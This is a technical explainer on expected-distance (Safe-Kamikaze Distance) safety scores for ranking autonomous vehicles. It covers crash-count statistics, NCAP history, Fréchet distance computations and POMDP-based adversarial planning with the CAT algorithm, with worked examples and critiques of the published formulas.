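# Expected-distance safety scores for ranking autonomous vehicles under uncertainty

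## What the score is for and the ideas it uses

An expected-distance safety score rates an autonomous vehicle by how far another road user's path would have to shift to turn a safe encounter with the vehicle into a collision. A tester simulates many encounters, measures that shift in each one and averages the results. A larger average is meant to indicate a safer vehicle.

The idea comes from the Australian National University (ANU). Cai Huang and Kurniawati introduced it as the Safe–Kamikaze Distance (SKD) in *An NCAP-like Safety Indicator for Self-Driving Cars* (2021). They call a path "kamikaze" if a pedestrian following it ends up colliding with the car. In *A POMDP Approach for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars* (2024), Ang and Kurniawati presented a new method of finding such paths, which they call colliding trajectories, and used the average distance to rank four driving systems.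 In both papers, the assessed vehicle meets an adversary, which is a simulated pedestrian or car that the test controls.

### Why crash counts are slow

The most direct way to compare two vehicles is to let them drive and count the crashes, but serious crashes are rare, so this takes a lot of driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how much. US traffic deaths in 2013 came to 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a vehicle has probability F of a fatal failure in any one mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the vehicle is no worse than the human rate sets F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and finds the number of miles that brings this chance down to 5%. That number is n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F), or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would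 need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Estimating the fatality rate to within 20%, at the same confidence, requires even more driving. The tester has to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Fleets are far larger now, and crash counts are good evidence on some questions. Waymo, which runs a driverless ride-hailing service in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo says the mileage is still too small for a statistical test of fatal crashes alone.

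Comparing one software release with the next is even harder. Waymo pools the crashes of all its releases because dividing the miles between them would weaken the statistics. Waymo has said that it drives over 4 million miles a week, so a release in use for four weeks would cover about 16 million. At Waymo's overall rates, that would mean roughly 11 crashes with any injury and most likely none with a serious injury. If the next release had eight injury crashes over the same distance, it might be safer or just lucky. A company with a hundred vehicles would collect even less evidence before its software changed.

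### The consumer rating as a model

The ANU researchers used crash testing as their model. The New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) began in 1979 at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. Joan Claybrook, who ran the agency at the time, described how it started in a speech forty years later, available on the website of NRSPP, an Australian road-safety programme. The legally required crash test was at 30 mph. Raising that speed was politically unfeasible because a long-disputed air-bag rule based on it had come out only in 1977. So NHTSA crashed cars at 35 mph and released the results by make and model, leaving buyers to put pressure on the manufacturers. Japanese small cars did badly in the first round, and by the press conference their makers had prepared statements about upgrades already under way. Star ratings followed in the 1990s.

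NHTSA still describes the ratings as a way for consumers to assess the relative safety of vehicles. The ANU score has the same purpose. It has no pass mark, and one vehicle's score means little without another's to compare it with.

The pace of crash testing does not carry over, because a crash test suits a car's structure, which changes over years, whereas driving software can change within days. The ANU team makes this point in the University of York's practical guidance page *2.1 System-level verification*, and adds that it is often unclear how an update affects the rare cases where catastrophic accidents happen.

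Rating programmes now test automatic braking as well as crash protection, and Euro NCAP, the European programme, does so by moving a pedestrian dummy into the car's path. The ANU guidance also criticises tests in which a mannequin is "dragged around" on a fixed trajectory, warning that a system can easily fool them once its makers know the scenarios. The scenarios in Euro NCAP's *Test Protocol* (2023) broadly fit that description. In one, an adult dummy walks out from the near side so that the car would strike it at 25% of the car's width if the car did not brake; in others, the impact point is at 50% or 75%. The set-up therefore accounts for the car's approach, but the dummy's motion does not change when the car slows down. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) add variation in the dummy's walking speed, though the laboratory still fixes that speed beforehand.

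Ang and Kurniawati want an adversary that adapts to each car it tests. They argue that such a test doesn't need to be secret, because a developer has no script to learn. That seems right about the adversary's moves, but a developer could still learn the scenarios and the safe paths the test starts from.

### The York project and the car-wash test

The 2021 paper on the SKD came out of an ANU demonstrator project funded by the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which began in 2018 as a partnership between the University of York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation. The partnership has run 26 demonstrator projects, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*. The University of York's *Automatic Testing Mechanism (ATM)* describes the purpose of the ANU project as an NCAP-like rating for robots and autonomous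 systems in general, so that users and regulators could compare them. Cars were the test case.

The guidance compares the eventual service to a car wash. An owner would bring in the vehicle, or perhaps upload a copy of its software, and come back 15 to 30 minutes later for the result. This would happen at least after every major update. Buyers would need to know what the score means but not how the test produces it. Standards bodies would have to decide which safe trajectories are acceptable, how testers may generate the colliding ones and how much statistical confidence a score needs. Otherwise, scores from two test centres would not be comparable.

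Cai Huang and Kurniawati's timings make the half-hour plausible for a single scenario. One simulated run took just under 11 seconds in the slowest case, so the 500 runs needed for one score would take about 92 minutes of computing, or 23 minutes across four processor cores. Rating a dozen scenarios would take twelve times as long on the same machine. The 2024 method takes longer because it plans for ten seconds at every step of a run. If each run had eight steps, for example, 500 runs done one after another would take one machine about eleven hours. In its own guidance, the project describes the mechanism as "still in its infancy".

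### From a safe crossing to a ranking

When a pedestrian crosses the road in front of a car unharmed, the crossing may have been comfortable or a near miss. If bending the pedestrian's path half a metre towards the car would have caused a crash, the car had very little margin, and a wet road or a slightly late reaction could have had the same result. If the pedestrian would have had to go several metres out of the way to be hit, both the pedestrian and the car had room for error.

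To turn this intuition into a test, the tester first picks a scenario, such as a pedestrian crossing a single-lane road, and runs the car's software in a simulator. The tester then builds an approximate model of the car's behaviour by observing it, without needing to see how the software works inside.

The next idea is the safe trajectory, a path on which the adversary gets through the scenario without a collision. Safe trajectories can come from recordings of real pedestrians, a regulator or simulation. For each one, a planning program is designed to steer the adversary into the car with as little deviation from the safe path as possible. Ang and Kurniawati wrote the Constraint-Aware Tree (CAT) algorithm for this. The program makes many attempts per safe trajectory because the same plan can lead to different outcomes.

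The method then measures the distance between each colliding trajectory and the safe trajectory it started from. Both papers use the Fréchet distance, which accounts for the order of the points along two paths but ignores their timing. The score is the average of all these distances. Cai Huang and Kurniawati used five safe trajectories with 100 colliding trajectories each, and Ang and Kurniawati used ten with 50 each, so a score averages 500 distances in both papers.

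To rank several vehicles, the tester scores each one in the same scenario and sorts them from highest score to lowest. Ang and Kurniawati compare only vehicles with similar hardware and different software, because otherwise a car with better brakes might outrank one with better software.

### Averages, spread and two kinds of uncertainty

Chance affects this procedure in more than one way, and an everyday example helps to distinguish them. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from either paper.

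Two cars brake for a pedestrian standing 12 metres ahead. Car A stops after 9, 10 or 11 metres, each equally likely, depending on the road surface and how soon its sensors detect the pedestrian. Car B stops after 6, 10 or 14 metres, also equally likely, so it hits the pedestrian one time in three, while car A always stops in time. The expectation of a random quantity is its average, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Both cars have an expected stopping distance of 10 metres. The variance, which measures spread, is the expected squared difference from the expectation. It is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67 square metres, for car A and (16 + 0 + 16)/3, or about 10.7 square metres, for car B.

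Stochastic uncertainty is run-to-run randomness of this sort, in how a vehicle moves and in what it perceives. It is a property of the vehicle, so a tester cannot remove it by watching for longer. The assessor's uncertainty is what the tester does not know. For example, car C stops in exactly 10 metres every time, so it has no stochastic uncertainty, but a tester who has never seen it brake might reasonably consider 6, 10 and 14 metres equally likely. This tester's description of car C is identical to the true description of car B, although car C never hits anyone. A few trial stops would resolve the tester's uncertainty about car C, but car B's stopping distance would still vary from run to run.

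Cai Huang and Kurniawati's experiments include both kinds of uncertainty. In their simplest simulated cars, the braking force varies at random by up to 10% and the speed by up to 5% per step, which is stochastic uncertainty. There are also gaps in the assessor's knowledge, because the program steering the pedestrian modeled the variation in speed but not in braking, and had only a noisy estimate of the car's position.

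### The adversary's decision problem

An adversary trying to collide with a car has to choose its steps without knowing exactly how the car will respond. Both papers describe this task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of choosing actions when the true state is only partly visible. The POMDP describes only the adversary's problem, so the car's own software can work in any way.

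The state, s, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In the 2021 paper, it includes the positions of the pedestrian and the car, and a few parameters that describe the car's driving strategy. An action, a, is a move the adversary can make, such as walking north-east at 2.5 metres per second or standing still. After each action, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which is called the transition function. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action.

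The adversary receives only an observation of the state, o, such as an imprecise reading of its distance from the car, with probability P(o | s′, a). It uses its observations to update a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. Suppose the adversary starts out believing that the car is equally likely to brake early or late. Suppose also that a car that brakes early has a 20% chance of still being at full speed 20 metres away, and a car that brakes late has an 80% chance. If the adversary observes the car at full speed at that distance, the probability it assigns to late braking rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 80%.

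The reward is a number assigned to each state and action. Here a collision has a large reward, and in the 2021 version straying from the safe trajectory incurs a penalty. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count somewhat less than earlier ones.

In this model, the assessor's uncertainty naturally belongs in the belief, and the randomness of the car's motion belongs in the transition function. But Cai Huang and Kurniawati also add an error term to the car's modelled motion to allow for the model being wrong, so some of the assessor's uncertainty enters the calculation as randomness in the car's motion.

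Three questions determine how much a ranking by average distance is worth. The first is how the score changes as uncertainty grows. Cai Huang and Kurniawati expect a more erratic car to score lower, but cars B and C suggest that a tester's ignorance could have a similar effect on a car that is not erratic. The second is which adversary the test should use. Using one that tries to cause a collision is a deliberate choice, and a pedestrian with other aims would produce different distances. The third is whether the ranking is fair to the vehicles, since cars A and B have the same average stopping distance but only one of them hits the pedestrian.

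## How the distance between two trajectories is measured and averaged

The score uses a single number for the distance between a safe trajectory and a colliding one, which usually differ in both length and shape. That number depends on which points the tester compares. It also depends on where the tester stops comparing, because the colliding trajectory ends at the car and the safe one continues across the road.

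### The Fréchet distance

Mathematicians usually explain the Fréchet distance with a man walking a dog. The man follows one path and the dog follows the other. Both can change speed or stand still, but neither can go backwards. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that allows them both to finish. For two paths P and Q, it is

d(P, Q) = inf over α, β of [ max over t of ‖P(α(t)) − Q(β(t))‖ ]

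Here t runs from 0 to 1, and α and β, the walking schedules of the man and the dog, are continuous functions from [0, 1] onto itself that never decrease. The maximum is the leash length that a given pair of schedules requires, and the infimum is the lowest such length that any choice of schedules can achieve or approach. The measure ignores timing because α and β can be any functions of this kind.

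A simulator records a path as a list of points, so the ANU researchers use a discrete version. Eiter and Mannila (1994), in *Computing Discrete Fréchet Distance*, gave a short procedure for it. Let c(i, j) be the leash needed to get as far as point i on one path and point j on the other. Then c(1, 1) is the distance between the two starting points, and

c(i, j) = max{ ‖pᵢ − qⱼ‖, min[ c(i−1, j), c(i−1, j−1), c(i, j−1) ] }

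The three terms in the minimum are the possible previous positions. Either path may have advanced by one point, or both may have advanced together. At the edges of the table, where one path is still at its first point, only one previous position exists.

The following example does not come from the papers. In Cai Huang and Kurniawati's experiments, the pedestrian walks at 2.5 metres per second and the simplest cars update every 0.3 seconds, so a pedestrian recorded at the same rate has a point every 0.75 metres. In this example, the safe path runs straight across the road from (0, 0) to (0, 3). The first coordinate is the distance along the road towards the car. On the colliding path, the pedestrian sidesteps towards the car after one step and is hit at (0.75, 1.5). Each entry below is c(i, j) in metres.

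| Safe path | (0, 0) | (0, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 1.5), collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.68 |
| (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| (0, 2.25) | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| (0, 3) | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.37 | 1.68 |

The bottom right entry is the distance between the two complete paths, about 1.68 metres.

The step rule printed in the two ANU papers differs from this procedure because it lets only one path advance at a time. Under that rule, a path sampled every 0.75 metres is 0.75 metres from itself, since one walker must move before the other. This is a known variant. Agarwal, Ben Avraham and colleagues (2012) also forbid simultaneous moves in *Computing the Discrete Fréchet Distance in Subquadratic Time*, and Har-Peled (2024) calls the restriction "not important" in his draft chapter *Fréchet distance*. He is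 right when points are closely spaced, because splitting a joint step into two single steps lengthens the leash by at most one step. But here one step is 0.75 metres, which is large relative to the 2.31 that the machine-learning car scored with computer-generated safe paths in the 2021 experiments.

The problem probably doesn't affect the 2021 scores, since Cai Huang and Kurniawati say they used Eiter and Mannila's algorithm and implementation. Ang and Kurniawati repeat the printed rule but don't name the code they used to compute distances. The printed formula also allows too few steps for both walkers to reach the end. Under that rule, two paths of m and m′ points need m + m′ − 1 positions, but the formula provides m. It reads more like a loose summary than a specification, but a standards body would need the exact version.

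Sampling also introduces a smaller error. Eiter and Mannila proved that the discrete distance is never less than the continuous distance and exceeds it by at most the longest step between consecutive points on either path. If a second pedestrian ran along the same safe line at 5 metres per second, the runner's sampled points would be 1.5 metres apart. The discrete distance between the two pedestrians would be 0.75 metres, even though their paths are identical and the continuous distance is zero.

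### What the average covers

In symbols, the SKD is

SKD(Φ, Ψ) = (1 / |Ψ|) × Σ_(φ ∈ Φ) Σ_(ψ ∈ Ψ(φ)) d(φ, ψ)

Φ is the set of safe trajectories, Ψ(φ) is the set of colliding trajectories generated from the safe trajectory φ, and |Ψ| is the total number of colliding trajectories. Ang and Kurniawati use the same formula with different letters. Each distance in the formula is the largest gap between two trajectories, and the score is the ordinary mean of these distances.

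The score is an average distance to colliding trajectories, rather than the distance to the nearest one. Cai Huang and Kurniawati say that, ideally, all the colliding trajectories for one safe path would be equally far from it, because each would be as close as possible. In practice, they sample colliding trajectories within a preset maximum distance, so a planner that finds needlessly long detours will raise a car's score even though the car has not changed.

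The formula also gives more weight to safe paths for which the planner finds more colliding trajectories. Suppose it finds 100 at a distance of 1 metre from one safe path and 20 at 4 metres from another. The formula gives (100 × 1 + 20 × 4) / 120, or 1.5 metres, whereas averaging each path first and then averaging the results would give 2.5 metres. The published experiments avoid this by using the same number of colliding trajectories for every safe path. If a test centre's planner sometimes failed to find that many, the centre would have to decide how to handle the missing trajectories.

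### Where the safe path ends

In the worked example, most of the 1.68 metres comes from the part of the crossing that the pedestrian did not complete. The distance runs from the collision at (0.75, 1.5) to the end of the safe path at (0, 3). If the tester cuts the safe path at 1.5 metres, level with the collision, the distance falls to 0.75 metres, which is the size of the sidestep. If the tester instead cuts it at the time of the collision, 0.9 seconds after the start, the safe path ends at (0, 2.25) and the distance is 1.06 metres.

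Neither paper mentions trimming the safe path where the colliding path ends. Ang and Kurniawati's planning algorithm stops at a collision or a time-out, so the colliding path ends there, but the formula uses the whole safe path. Both papers also interpret a distance of δ to mean that every point on the safe path is within δ of some point on the colliding path, which would include points beyond the collision. The code may still trim the paths. If it doesn't, the scores also reflect the part of the safe path after the collision, which has little to do with the car's margin for error.

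For example, suppose two cars each hit a pedestrian who never leaves the safe line. One car hits the pedestrian 0.75 metres into the crossing and the other after 2.25 metres. Without a cut, the distances are 2.25 and 0.75 metres respectively, so the car that struck earlier appears to have three times the margin. The distance also depends on the length of the recording. If the safe path in the worked example continued for another three metres along the same line, the distance would rise from 1.68 to 4.56 metres. A fair test would use the same safe paths for every vehicle, which removes some of this distortion but not the part that depends on where each vehicle hits the pedestrian.

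### Crashes caused by timing

Suppose the pedestrian stays on the safe line but waits at the kerb for 0.6 seconds before setting off, and the car hits the pedestrian at (0, 1.5). If the safe path is cut off at the collision point, the distance is zero. Without the cut it is 1.5 metres, but all of that comes from the unfinished part of the crossing, and it would be the same after a wait of six seconds. Cai Huang and Kurniawati require points equally spaced in time, but this does not help because the procedure can match one point on a trajectory to several on the other.

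Ignoring timing is a serious weakness in a measure of how close a safe encounter came to a crash. A pedestrian and a car collide only if they are in the same place at the same time, so a short delay can cause or prevent a collision. *CounterScene* (2026), which describes a method for turning recorded traffic scenes into simulated crashes, includes a following car that fails to slow down and a merging car that no longer gives way. Either car could cause a crash without changing its path, and a path distance would miss the difference. In another of the paper's examples, a slight change of steering leads to a head-on collision, and a path distance would register that change.

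The problem affects the ANU experiments to different degrees. The 2021 pedestrian can wait by standing still. The 2024 pedestrian always moves at 2.5 metres per second in one of nine directions, and can delay only by taking a longer route. In Ang and Kurniawati's lane-merging scenario, the two adversary cars can choose only their speed, with five options from 3 to 7 metres per second. If they stay in their lane, these choices don't change the line that either car follows. If each car's trajectories were measured separately, the distances between them would come entirely from the end points and the spacing of the samples.

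The paper defines trajectories for the adversaries jointly. Treating the positions of both cars as a single point in a larger space would help, because a change in the gap between them would then alter the joint path, though a slowdown shared by both cars would not. The meaning of the lane-merging scores therefore depends on a detail of the calculation that the paper does not specify.

### The largest gap, in metres

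Even when the crash involves a change of path, the Fréchet distance measures only the largest gap. A pedestrian who sidesteps by 0.75 metres for a moment and one who walks the whole crossing 0.75 metres closer to the car get the same value. *Jaywalking your Dog* (2011) calls the Fréchet distance a "bottleneck measure" and warns that it is very sensitive to local noise. A tracking error that puts one point of a recorded safe path three metres out of place can determine the distance by itself. Noise matters less for simulated paths, because their exact positions are known.

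Some versions of the Fréchet distance are less sensitive to outliers. *Jaywalking your Dog* allows shortcuts past outlying points, and *Barking dogs* (2024) applies a threshold so that a few extreme points cannot dominate the result. Neither suits this score very well, because a brief, sharp swerve may have caused the collision, and a measure that discounts outliers could discount the swerve.

Another difficulty is that a distance in metres does not reflect how unusual a movement is. Half a metre towards the car may be an ordinary wobble for a child on a bicycle but an unusual move for an adult on foot. The Fréchet distance also treats all directions alike, although stepping back to the kerb may be more natural than stepping forward into traffic. Two cars could therefore both score 0.75 metres when one is vulnerable to something pedestrians do every day and the other only to something they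 almost never do.

### Other ways to measure the change

The table below applies several measures to the sidestep and the wait. The velocity figures assume that the pedestrian arrives at the kerb already walking and can turn, stop and start instantly. The likelihoods are invented.

| Measure | Sidestep towards the car | Wait of 0.6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet, whole safe path | 1.68 m | 1.50 m |
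| Fréchet, safe path cut at 1.5 m | 0.75 m | 0 |
| Time-matched, largest gap | 1.06 m | 1.50 m |
| Time-matched, average gap | 0.53 m | 1.05 m |
| Dynamic time warping, safe path cut at 1.5 m | 1.50 m | 0 |
| Total change in velocity | 7.1 m/s | 5.0 m/s |
| Likelihood of the behaviour | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |

A time-matched distance compares where the pedestrian was with where the safe pedestrian would have been at the same moment, up to the collision, so it captures the wait. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) repeats the usual criticism that such a distance assumes perfect alignment in time and handles sequences that differ only by a shift in time poorly. This sensitivity to timing is a drawback for comparing driving styles, but it is more of an advantage in a crash test, because the shift may be what brings the pedestrian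 and the car together. However, the result depends heavily on speed. A one-second delay puts a pedestrian 2.5 metres behind, but puts a car travelling at 7 metres per second 7 metres behind.

Dynamic time warping also pairs points in order, but adds up the gaps instead of taking the largest. Eiter and Mannila describe essentially this variant of their own procedure. Adding the gaps gives one bad point less influence, although the total grows with the number of points. *TrajFlow* (2026), which uses both measures to judge artificial GPS tracks, describes dynamic time warping as capturing "temporal misalignment". That description can be misleading, because the procedure stretches time until the two paths fit. In the example of the wait, it therefore gives zero, as the Fréchet distance does.

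*Time Window Fréchet and Metric-Based Edit Distance for Passively Collected Trajectories* (Ding, Gao and Skiena, 2022) offers a compromise, a version of the Fréchet distance that matches only points close enough in time. The result is never smaller than the ordinary Fréchet distance. Mid-route delays shorter than the time window would still add nothing to the distance, while longer ones would count, so whoever chose the window would decide how much hesitation is normal.

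Effort and likelihood are two ways to judge how much a metre of distance between trajectories matters. In the table, the wait takes a smaller change in velocity than the sidestep and is far more common, so both measures rank it as the easier route to a crash, whereas the time-matched distances rank the sidestep as easier. *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness* (Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, 2023) starts from a related idea, simulating "misbehaving" road users to find the smallest departure from normal behaviour that could cause a collision. Likelihood comes closest to what a buyer would want to know, but estimating it requires a model of how people behave at the kerb, and the moves that matter most may be too rare to estimate well.

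*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) instead measures the margin in time, from the vehicle's perspective. Its score combines the safety time a situation requires with the predicted time of a critical event. This distinguishes a wide miss from a miss by a fraction of a second, which a path distance may not. But the score rates the path the vehicle actually drove and does not identify the change in someone else's behaviour that would have led to a crash.

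Ang and Kurniawati chose straight-line distance between points "for simplicity" and list the search for "more suitable alternatives to Fréchet distance" as future work. In the 2021 experiments, the distance calculation took about a millisecond in runs of two to eleven seconds, so even a measure a hundred times slower would hardly be noticeable. The planner is a harder problem, because it also uses distance in metres to search for collisions near the safe path. If only the final measurement changed, the score would apply the new distance to trajectories chosen for being close under the old one, and could miss an easier crash that is farther away in metres.

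## How the closest colliding trajectories are computed

The accuracy of a vehicle's score depends on how well the search finds nearby collisions. This search is difficult because the vehicle reacts to the adversary in ways the adversary cannot fully predict.

### Why the adversary has to plan under uncertainty

The simplest cars in Cai Huang and Kurniawati's experiments drive at 8⅓ metres per second and brake at roughly 3.5 metres per second squared once the pedestrian is within a distance of C × κ along the road. Here κ is the car's nominal stopping distance, (8⅓)² / (2 × 3.5), or 9.9 metres, and C is a multiplier that sets how cautious the car is. The researchers tried nine values of C, from 0.5 to 1.15.

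This example assumes that nothing is random and treats the car and the pedestrian as points. A car with C = 0.5 starts braking 5 metres away and is still moving at 5.9 metres per second when it reaches the pedestrian's position. The pedestrian only has to be in the lane at the right moment to cause a crash. A car with C = 1.15 starts braking 11.4 metres away and stops 1.5 metres short. The pedestrian has to walk at least 1.5 metres towards that car while it is still slowing down to collide with it. A pedestrian who plans for the wrong car will either miss the collision or make a needless detour.

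A tester rarely has a number like C for real driving software, and a trained neural network may not contain one. Cai Huang and Kurniawati therefore treat the task as a pursuit in which the adversary must infer the car's driving policy from how the car moves. The adversary needs a POMDP policy for this rather than a fixed path.

### The 2021 planner

The 2021 method includes the parameters of a simplified driving policy in the POMDP's state. The adversary can therefore update its belief about them as it watches the car, much as in the earlier example of early and late braking.

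The experiments used only part of this method. For the nine simple cars, Cai Huang and Kurniawati gave the adversary the true value of C, so those tests do not cover an adversary facing an unfamiliar driving policy. For the machine-learning car, they fitted a model to simulated driving beforehand. The adversary also assumes that the car perceives everything perfectly, so it can account for sensor failures only through the error term in its model of the car's motion.

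The penalty for straying from the safe path is proportional to the distance, and its size affects which route the planner chooses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collision is worth 100 points and each metre of straying subtracts 10. A route that strays 1 metre and ends in a collision 60% of the time is worth 60 − 10 = 50 points. A route that strays 3 metres and ends in a collision 95% of the time is worth 95 − 30 = 65, so the planner chooses the second route. If each metre subtracts 20 points instead, the routes are worth 40 and 35, so the planner chooses the first, and the same car gets a different score. The 2021 paper does not give the values it used.

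The penalty also differs from the score because it depends on the total distance over all steps, whereas the Fréchet distance depends on the largest gap. For example, the planner would choose to stray by 1 metre for one step (1 metre in total) rather than by 0.4 metres for five steps (2 metres in total), even though the second route has the smaller maximum.

A penalty discourages long detours without ruling them out, so Cai Huang and Kurniawati also capped the distance from the safe path. The cap excludes absurd detours, but it also limits how high the score can go, and collisions beyond it are not counted. The paper does not state the cap's value. The machine-learning car scored 5.70 metres with safe paths from real pedestrians, so the cap in that test must have been at least that large if it used the same distance measure. In their summary, the researchers wrote that ensuring closeness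 would require solving a constrained version of the problem.

### Limits instead of penalties

Ang and Kurniawati's Constraint-Aware Tree (CAT) is a planner of that kind. It replaces the penalty per metre with a limit in metres, using the standard ε-constraint method. This method optimises one objective while keeping the other below a limit, then repeats with different limits.

With a limit on how far the adversary can stray, a planner can choose routes that it would never choose under a fixed penalty per metre. Suppose the adversary has three routes. Route A strays 1 metre and causes a collision 30% of the time, route B strays 2 metres and causes one 50% of the time, and route C strays 3 metres and causes one 90% of the time. With a penalty of w per metre, and a collision worth 1, B beats A only if w is below 0.2 and beats C only if w is above 0.4. No value of w satisfies both conditions,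 so a planner with a penalty never chooses B, but a planner with a 2-metre limit does.

In *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, Li, Deng and Sun (2026) argue that hard limits defeat the purpose of a method meant to cause failures, and that the usual mathematics for handling them is too slow with a detailed simulator. Their search instead adds up separate terms for collision, comfort and natural behaviour. In simulated Hong Kong traffic, it caused a collision in 85% of runs, compared with 76% for a version without the extra objectives.

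A weighted sum suits Li and colleagues' aim of generating varied, realistic crashes, but a safety score should be easier to interpret. A regulator can interpret "A pedestrian can cause a crash without straying more than 2 metres", whereas a weighted total means little without the weights. CAT also avoids the slow calculations, because its limit applies to each position separately rather than to a total over the whole run.

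### How CAT plans a collision

CAT replans before every step. It first computes the smallest and largest distances that the adversary would have to move to cause a collision if nothing were random. It then divides the range between them into limits ε₁ < ε₂ < … < εₙ. The experiments on recorded traffic described below used ten limits.

Each limit εᵢ defines a separate planning problem, which is to hit the assessed vehicle as soon as possible without going farther than εᵢ from the safe path. Leaving the tube of radius εᵢ around that path ends the simulated run with a penalty. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary POMDP that existing solvers can handle. In the recorded-traffic experiments, the reward was 1,000 points for hitting the assessed vehicle, −1,000 for hitting anything else, and −1 for each step.

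A penalty for leaving the tube is weaker than a ban, because an action that risks leaving can still score higher than one that doesn't. Suppose a collision earns 1,000 points and leaving the tube loses 1,000. An action with a 90% chance of a collision and a 10% chance of leaving would be worth 800 points, while an action with a 60% chance of a collision and no chance of leaving would be worth 600. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) takes a stricter approach, in which the planner removes dangerous actions from its search.

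CAT does not penalise distance inside the tube, so with a 2-metre limit it scores a detour of 1.2 metres no better than one of 1.9 metres. Only a tighter limit would separate them, so the spacing of the limits can affect the score.

The printed definition of the tube needs a correction. Ang and Kurniawati define the distance from a position to the safe path as a Fréchet distance in which one path is a single point, which gives the distance to the farthest point of the safe path. Under this definition, a pedestrian standing at the start of a 3-metre crossing would be 3 metres from the path and would already have broken a 1-metre limit. Their description of the tube in words uses the nearest point, and their program presumably does too.

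Even with that correction, staying in the tube does not guarantee a small Fréchet distance, because CAT's search uses a different measure of closeness from the score. The sidestepping pedestrian in the earlier worked example is never more than 0.75 metres from the safe path, but the Fréchet distance between the complete paths is 1.68 metres.

#### One tree for all the limits

Solving ten planning problems separately would be slow, so CAT solves them together in a single belief tree. Each node in the tree is a belief, and each branch is an action followed by an observation. The problems have the same actions, observations and motion, and differ only in their rewards. Any belief the adversary can reach inside a narrow tube is also reachable inside a wider one. One tree can therefore work for every limit, as long as each node stores a separate value for each limit.

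CAT grows the tree with the Adaptive Belief Tree (ABT), a general POMDP solver that Kurniawati and Yadav introduced in *An Online POMDP Solver for Uncertainty Planning in Dynamic Environment*. ABT represents a belief as a set of sampled states and improves its plan by simulating episodes, each starting from one of the states in the current belief. At each step, ABT picks an action, and the simulator returns a new state, an observation and a reward. The episode then moves to the matching node and repeats. When it reaches a situation not yet in the tree, ABT adds a node and estimates its value with a simple default strategy.

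To pick an action a at belief b under limit i, the solver takes the one with the highest value of

Qᵢ(b, a) + c √( ln Nᵢ(b) / Nᵢ(b, a) )

Qᵢ(b, a) is the estimated value of the action, Nᵢ(b) is the number of visits to the node, and Nᵢ(b, a) is the number of times the solver has tried the action there. The square root is large for actions with few trials, so the solver keeps testing neglected options. After an episode, it updates each estimate along the route:

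Qᵢ(b, a) ← Qᵢ(b, a) + [ r + γVᵢ(b′) − Qᵢ(b, a) ] / Nᵢ(b, a)

Here r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount on later rewards and Vᵢ(b′) is the value of the next belief. If the old estimate was 400 and the tenth trial gives 900, the new estimate is 400 + 500/10 = 450.

ABT can also reuse parts of trees it has already built. According to the survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021), this makes it much faster than an earlier solver, POMCP, when similar beliefs call for similar actions, as they often do in robotics.

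#### Choosing which limit to sample

Before each episode, CAT has to decide which limit to work on. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. CAT chooses the limit j with the highest value of

Rⱼ + K √( ln Nⱼ / Nⱼ(b₀) ) + D (H − Rⱼ)

Rⱼ is the estimated collision rate under limit j. Nⱼ is the number of episodes for that limit, and Nⱼ(b₀) is the number of those that visited the current belief. H is a threshold collision rate that the tester sets, and K and D are constants. The last term is meant to direct more episodes to limits whose collision rate is below H, because further sampling might raise that rate above H.

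The printed formula cannot do this. D × H is the same for every limit, so it doesn't affect which limit scores highest. The remaining collision-rate term is (1 − D)Rⱼ, which favours high rates if D is below 1 and low rates if D is above 1, regardless of the threshold. Replacing H − Rⱼ with max(0, H − Rⱼ) would match the stated purpose, and the program may already do so.

CAT also saves time by using the result of one episode for several limits. If the limits are 1, 2 and 3 metres, for example, an episode in which the adversary strays as far as 1.4 metres before hitting the car counts as a success for the 2-metre and 3-metre limits and a failure for the 1-metre limit.

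But if an episode ends because the adversary leaves the 2-metre tube, we can't tell whether it would have succeeded within 3 metres. If the program counts successes toward the wider limits as well, but not failures, it will overestimate the collision rates there. For example, suppose 100 episodes with the 2-metre limit produce 40 collisions and 60 exits, and 100 episodes with the 3-metre limit produce 50 collisions. Adding only the 40 collisions to the second group gives 90/140, or 64%, instead of 50%. The paper does not explain how CAT deals with this.

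#### The threshold H

When the planning time runs out, CAT selects the smallest limit whose estimated collision rate is at least H and carries out the best action for that limit. It then makes a new observation and starts planning the next step.

Suppose the estimated collision rates are 10% within 1 metre, 45% within 2 metres, 82% within 3 metres and 90% within 4 metres. CAT plans within 3 metres if H is 80%, and within 2 metres if H is 40%. The lower H will probably produce closer collisions, but CAT will also miss more often. The "closest colliding trajectory" is therefore the closest one with an estimated collision rate of at least H.

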